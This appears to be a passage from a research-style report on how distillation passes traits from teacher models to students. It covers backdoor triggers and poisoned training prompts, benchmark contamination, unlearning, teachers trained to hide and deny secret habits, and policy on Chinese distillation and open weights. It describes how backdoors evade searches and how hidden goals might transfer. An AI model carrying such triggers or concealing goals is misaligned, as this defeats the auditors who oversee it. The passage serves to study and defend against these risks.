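| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Students trained on text learned essentially none of the backdoor behaviour. Across all four triggers, they refused 1.7 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 2.2 per cent before distillation. With the other three triggers, students trained on the probabilities for ordinary answers refused 6.5 to 46 per cent of the time. Most of these figures come from a single training run, but the gap between text and probabilities is far too large for that to matter much.

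The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, which no student ever repeated. A search for that sentence would therefore have missed the backdoor, even in the student that refused 85.5 per cent of the time. Some students made up a reason for refusing. When the trigger "19152" appeared in a request for the five best countries to visit, one student replied that it couldn't list countries to visit in 19152 and that the year might be a typo. A tester could easily mistake this for sensible handling of a faulty prompt.

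### Test answers that reach the student

The same study trained other teachers on GPQA questions, including all 198 used for scoring, and on practice questions for ARC-Challenge, a school science test. The students never saw a question from either test, but all four scored higher on GPQA after training on the teachers' text, by 2.0 to 4.0 points with number lists and by 3.1 to 6.6 points with ordinary answers.

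A gain of 5 points on GPQA is only ten questions, so each of these results is weak evidence on its own. The ARC-Challenge result is stronger because that test has almost six times as many questions. Qwen3-0.6B scored 57.3 per cent after learning from the ordinary answers of a teacher trained on the practice questions, and 49.2 per cent after learning from a teacher without that training. Some of the difference may be general skill at multiple-choice questions, since only the first teacher had been trained to answer with a single letter. The Gemma students barely improved on this test, but their teacher's score had not risen either, so there was no gain to transfer.

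Distillation can therefore inflate benchmark scores. Developers often check for contamination by searching the training data for test questions, but they would find none in the student's data. A company that distils a competitor's model has no way to know which tests the teacher trained on, so its student's scores may be too high without any dishonesty by the company.

The students acquired knowledge of the test more readily than the backdoor only when they learned from text. When they learned from their teachers' probabilities for ordinary answers, Qwen3-1.7B acquired about 17 per cent of its teacher's improvement on GPQA but 70 per cent of the backdoor. Gemma-4B acquired 19 per cent of the improvement and 85 per cent of the backdoor.

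### Why a trigger leaves little trace in ordinary text

Let $p_0$ be the original model's probabilities and $p_T$ those of the backdoored teacher. A well-hidden backdoor changes almost nothing when the trigger is absent, so for ordinary text $c$ and any next token $v$,

$$p_T(v \mid c) \approx p_0(v \mid c)$$

A student that starts as a copy of the original model already matches the teacher on such text, so the loss barely changes it. In the theorem on subliminal learning, this is the case where $J\Delta$ is close to zero. A broad trait, however, slightly changes the teacher's predictions at many positions, even in text on unrelated subjects, so each answer provides a little evidence of it.

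If the backdoor had no effect on the teacher's ordinary answers, training on probabilities would transfer no more of it than training on text does. Training on probabilities transferred a lot of it, so the backdoor must have affected ordinary answers slightly, probably because the trigger's everyday words also occur separately in ordinary questions. Suppose one of these words raises the chance of a refusal from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and 300 of the training prompts contain such a word. The teacher would then write an average of 0.3 refusals per dataset, so about three in four datasets would contain none. A student trained on probabilities would learn from the tenfold increase in all 300 answers.

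De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, found evidence for this explanation. They took Llama 2 teachers with six existing backdoors and trained students on the teachers' probabilities. With the trigger present, the students gave harmful answers to less than 6 per cent of harmful requests. One teacher gave harmful answers 93 per cent of the time, and its student 2 per cent. The triggers were rare words or phrases that hardly ever occurred in the training prompts.

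When the researchers designed backdoors to survive distillation, the backdoors' success rate in students reached about 60 per cent, and it rose with the share of training prompts that overlapped with the trigger. An attacker did not need to know exactly which prompts the developer would use. But an ordinary refusal test would have exposed some of these students. One Qwen student gave harmful answers 63 per cent of the time with the trigger and 45 per cent without it. A harmless backdoor that made the model answer in French was harder to detect. It even passed from a Llama 2 teacher to a Mistral student, which answered in French 69 per cent of the time with the trigger and 3 per cent without it.

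Dang and colleagues also trained an agent to behave destructively only after a trigger, and its student did not pick up the behaviour. But the teacher had learned the behaviour only weakly, so the result is weak evidence about whether a stronger backdoor would transfer.

### Triggers in the training prompts

Text is a much weaker barrier to backdoors if the training prompts contain the trigger. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, put a trigger in 2 per cent of about 10,000 prompts and compared different ways of distilling a 3-billion-parameter Llama model into a clean copy. The table shows how often the students gave harmful answers to harmful requests.

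| Method | With the trigger | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Response distillation | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Logit distillation on the teacher's text | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% |

The rates with the trigger varied by up to about 10 points between runs, so text and probabilities did about equally well, but on-policy distillation did clearly better. In response distillation, the training data contains the teacher's harmful answers, so a filter has a fair chance of finding them. In on-policy distillation, the data doesn't contain them because the student writes the text. When Fu and colleagues deleted the student's own harmful answers before the teacher scored them, the student still acquired the backdoor.

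A student with a backdoor may even look safer than it did before distillation. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, used teachers that were unusually good at refusing harmful requests unless a trigger was present. They trained Qwen students on about 1,000 prompts, 3 per cent of which contained the trigger. The students gave harmful answers to less than 5 per cent of prompts without the trigger, less often than before distillation. When the trigger was present, the rate rose to about 67 per cent for the 3-billion-parameter student and 50 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter one.

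Even ten prompts with the trigger were enough if training went on for long. The smaller student's rate was still near zero after eight passes through the data, but reached 67 per cent after sixteen. A slow start is expected with the reverse KL loss, because it barely pushes the student towards a word the student almost never writes. In the earlier example, where the teacher gives one of two words a probability of 0.9, the push is 0.009 when the student gives that word a probability of 0.001, 0.07 at 0.01 and 0.40 at 0.1. Many small pushes can therefore eventually make the behaviour common enough for the pushes to become much larger.

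Song and Zheng point out that this attack requires both a compromised teacher and prompts that contain its trigger. The attack is not evidence that backdoors arise spontaneously when the teacher and prompts are clean. Developers who write their own prompts are much safer than those who download them with the teacher.

Defences exist, but each has limits. Luo and colleagues limited how strongly the teacher's score could change the student, which delayed the backdoor but didn't reliably prevent it. Fu and colleagues replaced unusual words in each prompt with synonyms and checked whether the teacher's probabilities changed. If they changed a lot, the student learned from the teacher's predictions for the reworded prompt instead. This cut the harmful rate with the trigger present from 89 to 15 per cent. The method relies on the trigger being an unusual word, so a trigger made of common words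 would probably still work.

### Turning suppression into removal

Developers can train a model to suppress a dangerous ability, a process called unlearning. A little fine-tuning usually brings the ability back, which is a particular problem for open-weight models. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that distilling the suppressed model into a new one can come close to removing the ability.

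The researchers pretrained one small model on English and Korean and another on English text and arithmetic. They then suppressed Korean in the first model, and multiplication and division in the second. One method cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87 to 1 per cent, but also cut accuracy on addition and subtraction from 88 to 80 per cent. The researchers trained students with random initial weights to match the suppressed models' probabilities. They then tried to restore the lost abilities with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning, using the best of ten learning rates at each point. The suppressed models relearned quickly, but their students took much longer, in some cases almost as long as a model that had never seen the material.

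The result depended on the student's starting weights. In another experiment, the researchers trained two models to match the outputs of a teacher that had never seen Korean. The first already knew Korean, and the second started from random weights. Both ended up with nearly the same outputs as the teacher, but the first relearned Korean far faster than the second learned it. Training had changed what the first model wrote while leaving much of the ability in its weights. The second had learned only from the teacher's outputs, which showed no Korean ability.

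Starting from random weights means paying for something like a second pretraining run. The researchers therefore tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. With $\theta_{\text{sup}}$ as its weights and $N$ as random noise, the student starts from

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{sup}} + \alpha\beta N$$

A larger $\alpha$ destroys more of the hidden ability but requires more training to repair the model's other abilities, while $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. At its strongest, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60 to 80 per cent as many training steps. But each step also needs a prediction from the teacher, which by the earlier rules of thumb adds a third to the operations. The method therefore uses about 80 to 107 per cent as much computing power as retraining, so it saves little. Its main advantage is that the developer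 has to label only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data instead of all of it.

The results were less impressive on a more realistic problem, which used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and a test of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity. The method made relearning slower but lowered the general-knowledge score by an average of 4.9 points. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect they trained too briefly, on only 0.015 per cent as much text as the original pretraining.

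A company that distils a competitor's model is unlikely to get the same benefit. Its student normally starts from a base model that may have learned the dangerous material during pretraining. In that case, training on teacher outputs that leave out the material would at most teach the student to suppress what it has already learned.

### A teacher with a concealed goal

None of these experiments used a teacher that was hiding a goal, so they support only inferences about one. If the goal affected the teacher's behaviour only in rare circumstances, such as when nobody seemed to be watching, it would resemble a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training prompts. A student trained on the teacher's text would probably not pick it up, though one trained on the teacher's probabilities might. If the goal slightly changed many ordinary answers, it would be more like a broad trait, and a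 student could learn it from text too. The unlearning results suggest that a student with fresh weights might copy the teacher's good behaviour without learning whatever the teacher was hiding.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that distilling a teacher with a hidden goal could benefit developers whether or not the student inherits the goal. A weaker student that inherits the goal may be worse at hiding it, which would give auditors evidence against the teacher. If the student doesn't inherit the goal, the developer gets a capable and harmless model. The argument fails if the student inherits both the goal and enough skill to conceal it. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* rates such methods as mildly to moderately promising and notes that their effectiveness is hard to predict.

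*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. The teachers were 14 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each had a secret habit, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or encouraging users to become emotionally attached, and had been trained further to deny it. The researchers distilled each teacher into the original Llama model, using answers to ordinary chat prompts and the teacher's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens. They then asked teachers and students questions such as what made them different from other assistants.

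| Instruction before the questions | Teachers that admitted the habit | Students that admitted the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral description of the assistant | 4% | 16% |
| Encouragement to be honest | 7% | 40% |
| Direct request to reveal it | 22% | 65% |

The students' figures are the highest reached at any point in training, but the researchers found that the result did not depend on this choice. Students of an ordinary teacher hardly ever admitted to 12 of the 14 habits, so distillation itself does not usually produce false admissions. Students of a teacher with a hidden habit evidently learned about the habit more readily than they learned to hide it. For a few habits, admissions rose and then fell as training continued, perhaps because the student later learned to hide the habit. If so, auditors should start testing students early in training and repeat the tests often.

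Much of this transfer did not come from visible examples. One teacher became more excitable over a long conversation, a habit that answers to single questions can't show. Its students still admitted to the habit over 80 per cent of the time, compared with 22.5 per cent for the teacher. In a text-only version of the experiment, deleting every answer that displayed a habit did not significantly change how often the students admitted to habits.

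The method depends on a close match between teacher and student. When the student was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, built on a different base model from the teachers, it admitted the habit only 18 per cent of the time under the direct request, less often than the teachers did. That student was also much smaller, so the different base may not be the only reason. When the teachers had learned concealment through another training method, their students also rarely admitted the habit, doing so 7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for the teachers.

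These teachers had learned to deny a habit. They did not reason at length before answering, and none of them worked out for itself when to hide a goal. Prasanna and colleagues could not test a model that strategically evades audits because no available test model does so reliably. It is still unknown whether a student would inherit a goal that its teacher hides strategically.

### Buyers of text and holders of weights

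If a company buys only a teacher's text and writes its own prompts, its student is unlikely to acquire a backdoor whose trigger those prompts never contain. The student can still acquire broad values and inflated test scores. If the company also buys log probabilities, it may lose some of this protection, since Prasanna and colleagues' students needed only those of the 20 most likely tokens. The company would also struggle to use distillation to audit a closed teacher, because the best results came from students that shared the teacher's base model. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which uses distillation to find hidden preferences for an animal or a brand, requires access to both the suspect model and its base model.

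A developer that holds the weights can run such audits, inspect the teacher directly and choose a form of distillation that passes on fewer unwanted traits. In a separate experiment, Prasanna and colleagues used a Qwen teacher with a favourite animal to teach a Llama student mathematics. After training once on 16,000 different examples, the student named that animal 34 per cent of the time. Training sixteen times on the same 1,000 examples cut this to 2 per cent and preserved the gain in mathematics. But a preference for an animal is a very simple trait, and the researchers don't know whether the method would work against a hidden goal.

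Training on the teacher's text alone would be the safest choice against backdoors, but it takes more computing power than on-policy distillation. Developers short of chips therefore have the strongest reason to use on-policy distillation, the method that transferred backdoors most effectively.

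## Where the risk concentrates

A student can pick up faults from its teacher, its developer's choices or data the developer buys. If the developer releases the weights, users can introduce more. Mistakes from some of these sources affect far more models than mistakes from others, and the people who could correct a mistake are not always the ones who notice it.

### One teacher with ten students

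Suppose ten student models each have a 5 per cent chance of some fault, such as hiding their own mistakes. The expected number of faulty students is 0.5. If the chances are independent, the probability that five or more have the fault is about 0.006 per cent. Now suppose all ten learn from one teacher, which has a 5 per cent chance of the fault and would pass it to every student. The expected number is still 0.5, but either all ten have the fault or none do, so the probability that five or more have it is 5 per cent.

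Shared faults also make it harder to use one model to check another. If two models each miss a certain kind of error 5 per cent of the time, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error once in 400 cases. That rises to once in 20 if both learned from one teacher to miss the same errors.

Real students inherit only some of a teacher's faults. Let $q$ be the chance that the teacher has the fault and $\lambda$ the chance that any one student of a faulty teacher inherits it. If the students have no other source of the fault, then

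$$P(\text{five or more}) = q\sum_{k=5}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\lambda^k(1-\lambda)^{10-k}$$

With $q$ at 5 per cent, this gives:

| Chance of inheriting the fault from a faulty teacher | Expected number of faulty students | Chance that five or more share the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 5.0% |
| 75% | 0.38 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 3.1% |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.4% |
| No common teacher, 5% chance each | 0.50 | 0.006% |

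When students inherit the fault a quarter of the time, having a common teacher greatly reduces the average number of faulty students. But five or more students share the fault about 60 times as often as they would without a common teacher.

Many traits vary by degree, so every student may take on part of the fault. Write student $i$'s score on some harmful tendency as $\lambda T + e_i$. Here $T$ is the teacher's score, $\lambda$ is the share of it that passes on, and $e_i$ covers everything specific to that student. The variance of the average score of $n$ students is

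$$\lambda^2\sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}$$

If $T$ and $e_i$ have equal variance and each student inherits half of the teacher's score, the teacher accounts for 20 per cent of the variance in a single student's score but 71 per cent of the variance in the average score of ten students. A developer that looks only at its own student could reasonably consider the teacher a minor influence, even though it is the main influence on the group's average.

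Six of the Chinese developers drew on versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok and tried to take the best features of each, according to the NSA, CISA and FBI, so the example of ten students with one teacher is too simple for them. If four teachers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a fault, a student of all four has a 19 per cent chance of learning from at least one faulty teacher. But each teacher also supplies less of the data, which would probably weaken a trait like the harm acceptance in *Imprinting*. That trait largely disappeared from one student when half of its training answers came from an unaltered teacher. Using several teachers might do little against a trait like Gemini's blackmail, which rose even when Gemini answered less than 1 per cent of the prompts.

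Repairs also do the most good when made to the teacher, because they help every student that learns from it afterwards, though not those already trained. The teacher's owner has the weights and training records needed to make them, and has its own customers to protect.

### Students weaker than their teachers

If students are much less capable than their teachers, their faults may matter less. On 23 April 2026, the White House conceded that models from unauthorised distillation campaigns "do not replicate the full performance of the original". The statement is from NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, and is quoted here from Asia Times.

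This is a good reason to worry less about harms that require the very best abilities. But a model needs little ability to flatter its users, delete files too readily or accept small risks to other people, so there is little reason to worry less about those harms. Cheap students may also have more users than their teachers.

A student that trails its teacher can also be dangerous. A November 2026 report on Chinese models by the chairmen of two congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) cites an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. That American model had been considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while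 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. Distillation may explain only part of either result, but the gap in ability is too small to offer much protection.

The memorandum also claims, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, that distillation lets foreign developers "deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models". The experiments do not show that this is deliberate, since a student can end up with weak refusals without anyone intending it.

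### What the student's developer can change

The student's developer chooses the base model, the prompts, the form of distillation and any safety training that follows. The developer can therefore correct some faults that the teacher's owner doesn't know about, but can also introduce faults that the teacher never had.

Moonshot gave an example of both in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. The company traced the skill to security-related text in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed that text and those tasks but kept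 the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts by testing the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released version solved 81 per cent, and the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 per cent. The cuts removed about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

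AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to release weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is modest because it allows a very capable model as long as some other model is more capable, so the permitted level rises with every advance elsewhere. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash had already solved 85.7 per cent of the same tasks.

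Still, the example is strong evidence that developers can choose to add safeguards. Removing knowledge also suits open weights better than training a model to refuse, because a user can't just switch the safeguard off and would have to teach the model the missing skills again. But the developer must name the unwanted ability in advance, so this method would not have helped with values that a student picks up from a teacher's correct answers to science questions.

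The example also shows that some of the risk has little to do with the teacher. If Moonshot's explanation is right, K3.1 Pro became good at exploits largely through its developer's own data and reinforcement learning.

### Data of unknown origin

A supplier that sells one dataset to ten developers can spread a fault just as a teacher can, and the buyers may not know that they share a teacher. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe resellers that automatically hide details about who is using a model, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". A developer that gets its text this way relies on the reseller to say which model wrote the answers, and a dishonest reseller could substitute a cheaper model.

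Ordinary data suppliers are also a source of risk. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report cites a Forbes estimate that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year by selling training data to Chinese laboratories. If the people who write this data use chatbots to help write it, the buyer is distilling a model without knowing it.

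In three runs of the experiments on agents that delete files, Dang and colleagues discarded between 155 and 336 of the deleting teacher's 400 plans because the plans mentioned something destructive, compared with at most 3 of 400 from the control teachers. Such a high discard rate is an obvious warning about the teacher, but someone who buys only the cleaned data can't see it. Suppliers could publish the rate with almost no effort.

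Rewriting the bad examples didn't fully solve the problem either. In another test, Dang and colleagues gave a Llama teacher a strong preference for "chmod 777", a command that lets every user of a computer read, change and run a file. The teacher then wrote conversations in which an assistant solved unrelated computing tasks. The researchers replaced each such command with a stricter version, as a careful supplier might. A student built from the same Llama model still chose full access 7.7 per cent of the time, compared with zero for the original model.

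All of this evidence comes from laboratory experiments rather than datasets on sale. A purchased dataset is often a small part of a student's training, which should dilute many faults. A buyer can also keep the dataset's prompts and regenerate the answers with a teacher it knows. Suppliers are therefore probably a smaller source of risk than teachers for a developer that takes these precautions, but a larger one for a developer that fine-tunes a model on a single downloaded dataset.

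### Released weights in American companies

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can't recall them, and anyone can change them. Bot Mutiny reports, citing the House committees, that someone spent an estimated $4,400 to reduce the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest open-weight model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

A determined attacker can remove a student's refusals for a few thousand dollars, whether the student learned them from its teacher or from its developer's safety training. Refusals still matter for the many people who use the model without modifying it. Inherited values and backdoors matter for them too, and most users have no reason to look for these.

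American companies use such models widely, though nobody seems to know quite how widely. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the House chairmen's conclusion that low prices, easy customisation and good performance are drawing both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies to Chinese open-weight models. The committees studied three companies closely:

| Company | Use of Chinese models |
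|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | Has deployed 25 Chinese model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run |
| Anysphere | Built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor coding tool, on a Moonshot base model |

The committees call these cases illustrative, so the cases can't establish what share of companies does the same. The report also found that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of the past year's downloads from the leading repository of open models, but not every downloaded model is deployed, and the figure isn't limited to American users. Spending is an equally poor measure of adoption. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) notes that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

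Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States. According to IANS, the committees accept that this greatly reduces the risk of user data reaching China. But a server's location doesn't change tendencies in a model's weights. The committees cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. To a user, this behavior would look much like a backdoor, whether it came from a teacher model, a developer's instructions or an accident of training.

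Cursor's case shows how customers can use a model without knowing which model it was built on. Anysphere acknowledged Composer 2's Moonshot base only after an outside developer had identified it. A Cursor employee quoted by Fudan University estimated that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into that base. Testing would be needed to show whether training with the other three-quarters removed the base model's traits, and Cursor's customers couldn't have asked about this before they knew about the base.

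Released weights are probably the greatest concern for deliberate misuse. For unintended faults, the teacher and the student's developer matter more, because releasing a model spreads its faults but doesn't create them. A company that develops and releases a popular base model can do both, and its mistakes, like a teacher's, can reach thousands of derived models.

### Measures and the places they affect

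Most proposals try to stop unauthorised distillation rather than make students safer. The table shows the likely effect of each on the four places.

| Measure | Teacher | Student's developer | Data suppliers | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking access | Influences fewer students | Loses good answers as well as bad ones | Resellers face more obstacles | No effect on existing models |
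| Altering visible reasoning | Keeps its own accuracy | Gets a less accurate student | May resell altered text | Users may get unreliable models |
| Chip controls | Little effect | Has less computing power | Little effect | Fewer or later releases |
| Sanctions | Little effect | Pays more for distilling | Can punish proxy services | Existing copies still work |
| Records of data origin | Owner can trace a fault to students | Knows what it is buying | Must name the source model | Users learn a model's ancestry |
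| Testing teachers and students together | Finds faults before they spread | Finds inherited faults | Finds faults that filters miss | Must be repeated after each change |

#### Blocking access

Providers block accounts that appear to be distilling their models. Toner warned that many ways of doing this would also catch legitimate customers. Suppose, for example, that one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90 per cent of distillers but wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Of 100,000 accounts, it flags 90 distillers and 999 legitimate customers. Providers can investigate flagged accounts before banning them, but that takes staff and time they could spend on other kinds of misuse.

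Even a perfect block would have mixed effects on safety. It would stop a student from learning the teacher's faults, but also its caution. It also would not remove text the developer had already collected.

#### Altering the teacher's visible reasoning

A teacher's owner can instead make its answers less useful for training. Ma and colleagues had a second model rewrite a teacher's reasoning while keeping the final answers correct. With $S$ for the student, $T$ for the teacher and $\text{Acc}$ for accuracy, a successful rewrite has to satisfy

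$$\text{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}})-\text{Acc}(S_{\text{rewritten}})>\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{Acc}(T)-\text{Acc}(T_{\text{rewritten}})\le\epsilon$$

The rewritten text must greatly reduce the student's accuracy while leaving accuracy almost unchanged for the teacher's paying customers. An optimising model proposed several rewriting instructions at a time. The researchers trained stand-in students on the rewritten text, measured how much accuracy they lost, and gave the scores back to the optimising model for the next round.

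This defence cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent and left the teacher as accurate as before or slightly more so. Stronger students lost more, perhaps because they were better at learning the corrupted reasoning. The method assumes the student learns from a single teacher. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Chinese developers already check the quality of what they collect to detect such defences.

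Using the method as a safety measure could harm users, because it is meant to make the student unreliable and the developer may release the student anyway. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether such a student would refuse harmful requests or weigh risks sensibly.

Ma and colleagues also used rewriting to insert a watermark, a trigger paired with a response. The owner gives a suspected student the trigger and checks whether it produces the response. This test identified students with few questions and almost no false alarms. The watermark is in effect a harmless backdoor, and it passes through text because the training data contains the trigger. It could show which students learned from a teacher that later turned out to be faulty, though it can't make a student safer.

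#### Chip controls and sanctions

Chip controls limit what a developer can train, but they don't affect what its student model learns from a teacher. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that Chinese firms have found a way around each new chip restriction, most recently through distillation. It proposes penalizing distillation in three phases. The Commerce Department would first add DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it. A presidential order would then bar American cloud companies from selling them computing power for training and sanction individuals and proxy services. If the campaigns continued, the government would block the companies from doing any business with Americans.

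The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Fudan University lists as H.R. 8283, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April 2026. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require assessments of attempts to extract models, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The White House memorandum followed a day later and, according to The Next Web, committed the government to share intelligence with AI companies and explore ways to hold foreign developers accountable.

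Supporters of sanctions disagree about the legal basis. IAPS suggests a 2022 law against the theft of trade secrets, which would require the president to impose at least five of twelve listed penalties. Just Security's proposal for phased sanctions calls that law a weaker choice, because it is unsettled whether answers that a company sells to the public can be trade secrets.

Zhipu's record is a reason to doubt that listing alone would work. The Commerce Department put the company on the Entity List in January 2025, yet in September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI named it among the six developers conducting distillation campaigns. But Zhipu was listed for helping to modernise China's military, so the listing gave it no particular reason to stop distilling. A penalty that the government promised to lift if distillation stopped might work better. Sanctions could also make it harder for American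 and Chinese researchers to discuss safety, so the phased proposal includes an exception for such talks.

#### Records and tests

Smalley reports that the House chairmen want a standard for recording where models come from, and an "AI bill of materials" that lists a system's components. Such records would help most with bought data and released weights. If a teacher proved faulty, companies could find out which of their models had learned from it and replace them. DoorDash told the committees it could switch models for most of its uses almost immediately, but switching one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

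A developer that used a teacher model without permission can't list it in its records without admitting that it broke the provider's terms. Stronger penalties would make developers even less willing to admit this. A government that wants both honest records and severe penalties may therefore have to offer some protection for disclosure, or rely on watermarks and other evidence that the developer doesn't control.

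Testing teachers and students on the same prompts doesn't depend on anyone's honesty about the data. To tell two rates of harmful behaviour $p_1$ and $p_2$ apart, with an 80 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, each model must answer about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

prompts. Distinguishing 5 per cent from 10 takes about 430 prompts per model, and distinguishing 0.1 per cent from 0.2 takes about 23,500. These tests should include ambiguous decisions as well as harmful requests, because several of the students in earlier experiments refused normally and still made worse choices.

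The best test design also includes a student of a different teacher as a control. Testing can't find a backdoor if nobody tries its trigger, but it is the only measure here that can reveal an inherited fault in all four places. Anyone who can buy access to both models can run the test, but blocking a developer's access to its teacher would make that harder.

### Whether blocking moves developers to other teachers

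There is good evidence that blocked developers find another way in. Proxy services replaced banned accounts within hours, according to the proposal for phased sanctions. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe systems that automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one.

There is less evidence that developers switch to other teachers, but it supports the same conclusion. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models after safeguards slowed its work, and Zhipu settled for models whose safeguards it judged weaker. These are individual cases, so to measure the effect, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other providers would have to compare traffic from the same developers before and after one provider tightened its controls.

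Such a switch could make students less safe. A developer that goes wherever access is easiest will tend to choose teachers whose owners monitor misuse least, and those models may also be worse at refusing. If it moves to an open-weight teacher, it gets the full output probabilities, which pass on backdoors more readily than text does. IAPS recommends industry-wide minimum standards, partly to help smaller providers that can't build good defences themselves. Common standards would also leave developers with fewer easily accessible teachers to switch to.

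Using more teachers doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of a shared fault either. Suppose five of the ten students in the earlier example move to a second teacher, and each teacher has an independent 5 per cent chance of a fault that it always passes on. The chance that all ten students have a fault falls from 5 to 0.25 per cent, but the chance that at least five do rises to almost 10 per cent. The chance of a widespread fault becomes very small only if the students are spread over many teachers.

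### Whether scarcity leaves less for safety work

A shortage of chips gives a developer only a limited reason to cut safety work first, because that work seems to need little compute, though customers do notice a weaker model sooner than a less careful one. The ThinkSafe experiments suggested that restoring refusals might take little more than 1 per cent of the chip time of the illustrative fine-tuning run. Tests would use even less. If two models with 32 billion active parameters each answered 23,500 prompts at 1,000 tokens per answer, they would use about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of that run.

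Scarcity would mainly affect controlled comparisons. Training a second student on another teacher's answers could double the compute needed for fine-tuning. A small pilot would need less, but it might miss a trait that grows with the amount of data. A developer short of chips could easily test its student but might lack the compute to find out where a fault came from.

Moonshot did make such a comparison for K3.1 Pro, with and without the cyberattack material, and also used much more computing power for post-training than it had for K3. This is evidence against the claim that a shortage of chips rules out careful safety work. But the comparison covered only one ability, and Moonshot made it before the United States restricted the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

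Fudan University predicted in May that American restrictions on distillation could suddenly raise the cost of aligning models late in training, and would later push developers to innovate. The prediction included no figures and was about losing access to teacher models rather than chips. There seem to be no public figures on how Chinese developers divide their computing power between safety and other work. The release of Kimi K4 could provide some evidence. If Moonshot has fewer chips by then and again publishes results with and without its safety measures, scarcity will not have ended that work, but if it publishes none, a chip shortage will be only one of several possible reasons.
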